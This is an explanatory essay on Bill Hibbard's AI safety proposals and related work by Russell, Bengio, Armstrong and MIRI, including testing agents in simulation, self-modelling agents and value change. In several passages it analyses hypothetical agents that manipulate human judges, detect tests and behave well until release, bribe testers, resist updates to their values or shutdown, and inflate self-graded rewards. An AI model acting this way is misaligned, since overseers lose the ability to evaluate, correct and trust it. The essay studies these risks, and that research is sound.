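The conclusion also depends on what the modelled people see. They explore a short interval at the end of a possible future, so they may rate that future highly if the signs of a coming disaster are out of view. Because the agent picks the highest-rated of an enormous number of futures, it will tend to find ones that exploit mistakes in the modelled people's judgement. Some futures might contain displays that persuade anyone who inspects them to give a high rating. Modelling the judges on people as they are now stops the agent from altering them beforehand, but it can still influence them through what it shows them.

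Hibbard admitted he could not prove that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He noted that the judges look at a future without living in it, and that human values do not meet the consistency conditions for a utility function. He called the design "intrusive and manipulative", though he thought this likely of any superhuman AI. He also wanted the agent to update its utility function as people's values change, which can conflict with maximising the current one. He thought competition between people was a greater danger than faulty design. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that trusting the collective judgement of humanity is also risky, since the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

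### Russell's principles and lasting uncertainty

In 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under control. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) saw Russell's agreement as a form of vindication for his own largely forgotten paper. He quoted Russell's three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

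The first and third principles match Hibbard's design closely. Russell also imagined a machine that learns a separate preference model for each of the billions of people on Earth, and he suggested that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they prefer. On the second principle, Hibbard pointed out that his agent knows nothing about human preferences until it has learned a model. But in his design this uncertainty has no effect once the acting agent takes over. That agent computes every rating from one model and the history up to the present, so when it plans ahead, nothing it might observe later can change a rating, and it has no reason to check with a real person.

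An agent that remained uncertain about human values while acting would have a reason to ask people first. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that people would value its plan at +10 and a 40 per cent chance that they would value it at −10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first, and dropping the plan if people object, has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If the agent were certain of the +10, it would gain nothing by asking. By the same arithmetic, an uncertain agent does better to let people switch it off, provided they are good judges of what they want.

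Hibbard also wrote that his agent follows Russell's advice to give some probability to every logically possible preference. That is doubtful, because the agent keeps only the most probable program. This program may allow for several answers from a modelled person, but if it gives a preference zero probability, the agent ignores that preference, even if the second most probable program gives it a high probability.

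### Bengio's Scientist AI

The learning agent closely resembles the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Training fits the system to a fixed set of data, and no reward depends on the effects of its answers. Hibbard used similar reasoning in Proposition 2.

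Scientist AI instead keeps many theories, weighted by their probability. Suppose one theory has a probability of 51 per cent and implies that an action is harmless, while another has 49 per cent and implies that it is deadly. Hibbard's agent would adopt the first theory and treat the action as harmless, whereas Scientist AI would report a 49 per cent chance of death. Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1 per cent would block the action with a 5 per cent chance of extinction that Hibbard's acting agent accepts.

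Hibbard's learning agent reports a model, while Scientist AI answers a series of questions, and its answers can affect what it predicts. A published election forecast, for example, may change the result. Bengio and colleagues suggested asking instead what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world. They also considered whether a theory could fit the data but contain a hidden agent with its own aims. They expected the preference for short theories to count against such a theory, since ten extra bits of instructions would divide its weight by 1,024. Under Hibbard's formula, the same ten bits would divide it by more than a million. The penalty helps only if the theory would work as well without the hidden agent.

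Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, dealt with imperfectly trained learners, which Proposition 2 leaves out. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the risk of a given harm above a set limit. They proved that, under stated conditions, the chance that training produces such a predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target about equally well, and the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a million and the factor is 1,000, the chance is at most one in 1,000. They argue that both numbers should be small because serious deception takes many coordinated errors, which training does not reward, but they do not prove this. The bound does not cover misuse, honest mistakes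 or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

Bengio's plan includes such agents. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that the predictor could be the foundation for an agent with similar guarantees. Hibbard's acting agent also depends on a model from a learner that does not act, and most of the difficulties in his proposal arise at the second stage, when the agent uses that model to act.

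### Testing a design in a simulated world

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard's other AGI-12 paper, also uses the learning agent. It proposes a system to show designers the consequences of a utility function, which may be hard to see in advance. The learning agent supplies a model of the real world up to the present, and the proposed agent acts in a simulation based on that model. At each step the agent chooses an action and the model generates a random observation using the learned probabilities. Each run continues to a chosen final date, and repeated runs give a sample of possible futures. Designers could then explore these futures in a display that combined features of Google Earth and Hibbard's own Vis5D, and compute statistics on human health, wealth and intelligence.

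Hibbard did not expect accurate forecasts. The display would show the future that the agent predicts will maximise its utility, which may be enough to expose a bad utility function. But the agent predicts with the same model that runs the simulated world, so its beliefs about how that world works are always correct. The test therefore cannot show what the agent would do in the real world if its model were wrong.

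Hibbard defined the agent's utility in terms of the simulated world and set it to 0 after the final date. This cut-off distorts the agent's behaviour as the date approaches. Suppose the agent can give up 0.5 of utility now to gain 0.1 at every later step. Ignoring the discount, this raises its total utility only if more than five steps remain, so near the end the simulated agent turns down trades that a real one would accept. It also has no reason to begin a seizure of power that would benefit it only after the final date. Hibbard advised choosing a final date later than the period the designers want to study.

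Hibbard required that nobody look at the simulated world until the run had ended. He worried that the agent might learn from the model that people test AIs in simulations, and that it is in one. It could then leave a message in the simulated world, offering to serve a user in the real world who altered the simulation to raise its utility. If users see the message only after the run, they can no longer do anything the agent values, so it gains nothing by writing one. Hibbard relied on Proposition 4 to rule out the agent giving itself aims beyond the final date. He did not claim to have resolved these issues completely.

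Hibbard saw the greatest risk in the users, who might be tempted to make the system act for them in the real world even if no one bribed them. He thought society could learn from its experience managing nuclear weapons. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that test results should be public.

In the book, Hibbard also argued that the agent would not behave well in the simulation just to win its release, because its utility depends only on the simulation. That safeguard works only if the testers can choose the agent's utility function. Developers train current models rather than writing explicit utility functions for them, so they cannot limit a model's aims to the test or make those aims end on a set date. Hibbard foresaw that a capable system might know it was in a test, and Bengio and colleagues point to recent evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust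 their behaviour.

Even with an explicit utility function, an agent that cares only about a simulation is useless outside it. Before releasing the agent, its designers would have to redefine its utility in terms of the real world, so the released agent would have different motives from the one they tested. If they tested the redefined agent instead, it could have a reason to behave well until its release.

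## Self-modelling agents and the book Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014–2015)

Hibbard's 2012 agents can complete any finite calculation, however long it takes. A real machine has limited memory and speed, so it must approximate. The computation needed to find the best environment model grows exponentially with the length of the history, and planning through every possible sequence of actions and observations requires even more. Better approximations bring higher utility, which gives the agent a reason to acquire more computing power. But the benefit of an upgrade is hard to calculate. To work out in time what it would decide with twice the hardware, the agent would already need that hardware, because the environment keeps changing while it slowly simulates a faster version of itself.

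Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, a short paper for AGI-14 in August 2014, replaced planning ahead with learning from experience.

### Scoring the past

At each step the agent goes back over its history and scores every action by the discounted utility that followed it. If *t* is the present step, the score of the action at step *i* is

score(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γ · u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i) · u(hₜ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

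Suppose γ is 0.5 and the utilities from the action up to the present are 1, 0 and 1. The numerator is 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25, the denominator is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and the score is about 1.43. This is the total the agent would get if the same three utilities repeated forever, and no action can score more than 2. The division lets the agent compare an old action, which has a long record, with a recent one.

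The agent adds the scores to its history and learns the program that best explains the enlarged history. Because this program must reproduce both the scores and the observations, it models the agent's own evaluations along with the environment. The agent uses it to predict the possible scores of each action it could take next, and takes the action with the highest average score. The agent looks no further ahead, so it needs no assumption about what hardware or program it will have later.

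Hibbard took his analogy from chess. Ferreira had found an approximate relation between how deeply a chess program searches and how well it plays, so one can estimate an improved program's strength before building it. The agent would learn a similar relation between its resources and its scores. In an email, Hibbard (2015) quoted a version of this idea by Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. If an agent's average score has risen with every hardware upgrade, even a model far too small to simulate the world can predict that another upgrade will raise it again.

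A new agent has no past upgrades to learn from, so in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* the designers force upgrades and damage on it during a training stage. Scores can still understate an upgrade's value when its benefits come late. If γ is 0.9 and an upgrade brings three steps of zero utility followed by a utility of 1 at every later step, its true value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, but its score is 0 after three steps and about 4.2 after six.

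The design is also circular if the utility function is model-based, as Hibbard wanted. The scores depend on utility, utility depends on the model, and the model depends on the scores. He removed the circularity by computing utility from the environment model of an earlier step.

The book adds the option of acting at random, which helps against an opponent that can predict the agent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Hibbard ran software contests between players that learned each other's habits using lookup tables. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. A player who chooses at random wins half the games against anyone. When the self-modelling agent acts at random,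 the history it uses to learn scores records only that it chose at random, not which action came up. The agent can therefore learn that choosing at random wins half the time, even when deliberately choosing heads or tails loses.

### Self-AIXI and other self-predicting agents

Hibbard did not prove that an agent that learns this way will end up acting well. The score of a past action depends on what the agent did afterwards, including its mistakes, so an action that created a great opportunity scores badly if the agent then wasted it.

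Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proved a convergence result for a similar agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through all its possible futures, as AIXI does. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted collection of possible environments, but it also keeps a weighted collection of policies that might be generating its actions. It values each action by assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards, then takes the best one. That action is at least as good as its predicted behaviour and is added to the history as evidence, so the next prediction takes any improvement into account.

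The proof uses a bound on how far an agent can fall short of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If changing only its next action would gain less than β on average, the agent's shortfall is less than β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). The number α limits how much larger the shortfall can be after an unusual action than after the agent's usual ones. With β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 0.18. As the agent learns to predict itself, β and the shortfall both approach zero. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition on α. They also assumed that Self-AIXI's collections include the true environment and its own policy. In experiments with computable approximations, self-prediction beat planning in three environments and equalled it in two.

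The theorem does not solve Hibbard's original problem, because Self-AIXI has unlimited computing power and nothing to gain from an upgrade. It also concerns an agent that pursues reward, and once such an agent performs as well as AIXI, it will have the same reasons as AIXI to use a delusion box.

Other writers have discussed self-prediction less formally. *World-models containing self-models*, a forum post, argues that computable agents can learn about themselves as they learn about the world. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* applies the idea to language models, treating their outputs as actions whose results feed back into their predictions. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) raises the more immediate concern that a language model that grades its own work may gain control over its reward. Wording that inflates the grade is harder to notice than a simulated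 agent switching on a delusion box. Hibbard's agent also scores itself, but it applies a fixed rule to a utility function that its designers chose.

### Values that are meant to change

Hibbard wanted his agent to update its utility function as its model improved and as people's values changed. But an agent that maximises its current utility function has a reason to cancel the update. He called this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described it as a conflict between learning future values and following current ones.

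Armstrong's example is an agent that gives equal probability to two moral theories, one that values cakes and one that values deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which theory is right. If it judges its later actions by its present, divided values, it prefers not to ask. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, for an average of 1. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5.

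Judging each outcome by the values the agent would then have only partly solves the problem. If the agent can tell in advance that the answer will be "cake", it still prefers not to ask, because asking is worth 1 and staying ignorant is worth 1.5. Armstrong therefore required that no action should change the agent's expected probability for any theory, even given some further fact. He also designed an "indifferent" agent, which gains nothing by blocking or encouraging a change in its values.

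Hibbard's solution was to make the updates part of what the agent learns. In the book's version, the agent scores each past action using human values as they stood just before it, so the values change from one action to the next. The model learns this whole procedure, so updating is no longer an extra step that the agent might delete because it does not raise utility.

The definition is no longer inconsistent, but the agent can still have a motive to prevent change. Suppose people today rate one way of life, A, at 0.9 and another, B, at 0.5, and that more education would reverse their ratings. The agent will later switch to B if it allows the education, and keep A if it prevents the education. Since the formula scores both outcomes by today's values, preventing the education scores higher. Armstrong's first calculation has the same fault. Hibbard acknowledged that he had no proof that the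 agent would keep to its designers' intentions, and claimed only that his design made tampering less likely.

Everitt and colleagues found that an agent must judge the future by its present values if it is to modify itself safely, so the two aims conflict. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced work on the same conflict for the workshop where Armstrong and Hibbard presented theirs. That work analysed utility functions meant to make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from doing so. None of the proposals met all the requirements.

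### A filter against corrupted rewards

Letting the judges' values change over time reintroduces the error in Hibbard's 2001 proposal, because an agent might change people to make them easier to please. Hibbard (2015) addressed this danger in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) workshop in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015. The revised edition of the book describes a filter in detail.

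For each past action, the agent calculates how people just before the action would value everything that followed. It then calculates how people at each later step would value the same events, and subtracts the first value from the second. A positive difference suggests that the action made people easier to please. Hibbard offered three possible tests: no difference can be positive, the average difference must not be positive, or the sum must not be positive when later differences are given more weight. An action that fails the chosen test scores 0.

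The second and third tests can disagree because the third gives later differences more weight, so it detects a gradual rise that the average misses. If the differences at three successive steps are −0.3, 0 and +0.2, their average is negative and the action passes the second test. The third test multiplies them by 1, 2 and 3 and adds the results, which gives −0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.3, so the action fails.

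None of the tests separates the effect of the action from other causes. If people grow more contented for unrelated reasons, the strictest test scores every action 0, which gives the agent no basis for choosing. The filter also makes the education example worse. If the switch to B comes quickly, educated people rate what followed at 0.9, while people before the education rated it at 0.5. The difference is positive, so allowing the education scores 0. Preventing the education leaves everyone's values unchanged and passes the filter. Yet Hibbard hoped that a good AI would educate people, bringing their values closer to the common good.

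### The finite-universe argument

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves its goal. To build a successor of the same kind, the agent has to trust what the successor proves. It cannot justify that trust if both reason in the same theory, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The successor must therefore reason in a weaker theory than its builder. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

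Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, gave an example of a stack of theories that would let an agent rewrite itself seven times before the stack ran out. They also showed the danger of an agent trusting its successors too much. In their example, an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone, its successor will either press it or have good grounds for leaving it to the next one. The agent concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it does nothing. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

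Hibbard thought that agents could avoid these difficulties because the universe is finite. He cited an estimate that it can hold at most 10^120 bits of information. Gödel's theorems depend on infinitely many numbers, but with a finite number of objects, one can settle any statement by checking every case. For example, in a system with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where 1 + 2 = 0, one can check that every number has a partner that brings it to 0 by trying 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. A theory of this kind is consistent and complete.

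But a finite check can be far too long to carry out. A claim about every possible 300-bit input covers about 2 × 10^90 cases, while the universe holds at most 10^90 bits, by an estimate that leaves out gravity. An agent would need short general proofs instead, and Hibbard conceded in the book that it might lack the resources to find them. He correctly regarded this as a different problem from Gödel's, but it can have the same result, because an agent that cannot finish checking its successor must still decide whether to trust it.

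The argument for never pressing the button fails if time has a final step, because the agent then has no successor to leave it to. An agent indifferent to timing may still wait until that step, and Hibbard's calculations in the book run for a trillion years. His own agents discount later utility, so they have a reason to press it early. Fallenstein and Soares noted that a system based on probabilities rather than proofs had run into almost the same paradox, which suggests that abandoning formal logic is not enough to avoid it. They accepted that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but expected self-improving agents to use it on their successors' source code.

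### The book and its politics

Hibbard put *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* online in November 2014 and revised it a year later. The book restates his work on model-based utility, learned human values and testing, expands the self-modelling design, and places all this within an argument about politics. He listed eight components of the complete proposal and called its complexity a weakness, since a complex design is likely to contain errors.

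The book opens with an imagined company, Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion to talk to all day. A central AI learns from these conversations who influences whom and how ideas spread. Hibbard contrasted this AI with a self-driving car. Engineers design most of the car's model of the road, so they can build in detailed safeguards. Nobody designs the Omniscience AI's model of society, and no human brain could understand it. When the chief executive gives up and tells the AI to maximise profits, it has the means and the motive to manipulate the public.

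Hibbard's second concern was inequality. In MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from March 2015, he pointed out that human IQ follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts only about one person in a billion above 190. The largest trucks, ships and computers, however, are many times the average size, and he expected the same of minds once people could manufacture them. The rich would buy greater intelligence and use it to get richer. The most intelligent minds would use languages that ordinary people could never learn, which might end democracy in practice. An AI that gave weight to everyone's values might take democracy's place.

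His utility function can just as easily serve the owners. In the book, Hibbard replaced the equal weights with weights proportional to each person's shareholding. In the extreme case, one person has all the weight. This is largely why he ranked political risk above technical risk. He believed researchers would solve the technical problems, but a technically correct system would still serve whoever chose the weights. Rival companies or nations might also neglect safety to finish first, while a single worldwide system would give its controllers absolute power. He did not claim to resolve that dilemma, and he told MIRI that his technical and political chapters were only weakly linked.

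Hibbard stressed transparency more than any other remedy. He argued that the developers of advanced AI act on behalf of all humanity, so the public should be able to see their designs and how they manage them. This would expose an owner who had given the AI a selfish goal, but it would do less to expose manipulation by a system like the Omniscience AI, whose learned model Hibbard described as beyond human understanding.

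### Was the work premature?

In the interview, Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI raised an objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who had compared designing specific protections against advanced AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Hibbard replied that the first car designers could foresee some dangers. They knew from carriage accidents that people travelling at speed get hurt, and that a concentrated store of energy can burn or explode. He argued that some dangers of AI can be foreseen too, because a useful AI will have to know a great deal about people, who will be unable to check its every action. He added that no single car carries all of humanity, so society has time to learn from crashes, but it may not have that time with AI.

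*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014), published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, had given a more general defence of studying AI systems before they can be built. Exploratory engineering means working out what known laws imply about devices that nobody can build yet, as the theorists of spaceflight did before the first satellite. Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed to do the same for AI by deriving the behaviour of whole classes of agents from their mathematical structure. They also rejected the idea that AI can do little harm as long as it remains a tool, since automated trading programs had lost Knight Capital $440 million on 1 August 2012.

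These replies are more convincing for hazards than for remedies. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box applies to reward-seeking agents however they are built, so it could be made before any particular machine existed. Littman was objecting to specific mechanisms, which do depend on how the machine works. Hibbard's filter, for example, needs an explicit utility function and a model that contains individual people. Hibbard argued that the framework is general because a utility function can express any complete and consistent set of preferences. This guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that engineers can find it inside a trained system or write it into one.

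### Reception and later statements

Later researchers on reward tampering took up Hibbard's model-based utility functions. Fallenstein discussed the self-modelling agent with him at the Austin conference and summarised it for colleagues at MIRI, where Hibbard had been a research associate since December 2012. Tim Tyler's April 2016 review of the book focused on the chapter about self-delusion, and Hibbard thanked him for a fair review.

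Most of Hibbard's public statements after 2015 were about politics. In March 2016 he published an article and a petition calling for transparent AI, and then answered critics who feared that open-source AI would teach careless or malicious people to build dangerous systems. In May 2016 he wrote that he had long thought the social and political dangers were more serious than the technical ones. That October he called for transparency again in a submission to the White House.

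In a late 2018 talk published by PBS Wisconsin, Hibbard told the audience to picture AI as a large data server with billions of eyes, ears and voices rather than as a robot. He praised a European Union law that gives citizens a right to know what organisations do with their data. He also opposed rights for robots, arguing that engineers can build machines that cannot suffer.

In May 2023 Hibbard wrote an article on transparency, which *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* rejected. In June 2025 he added a call for AI transparency by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to his list of writings and links.
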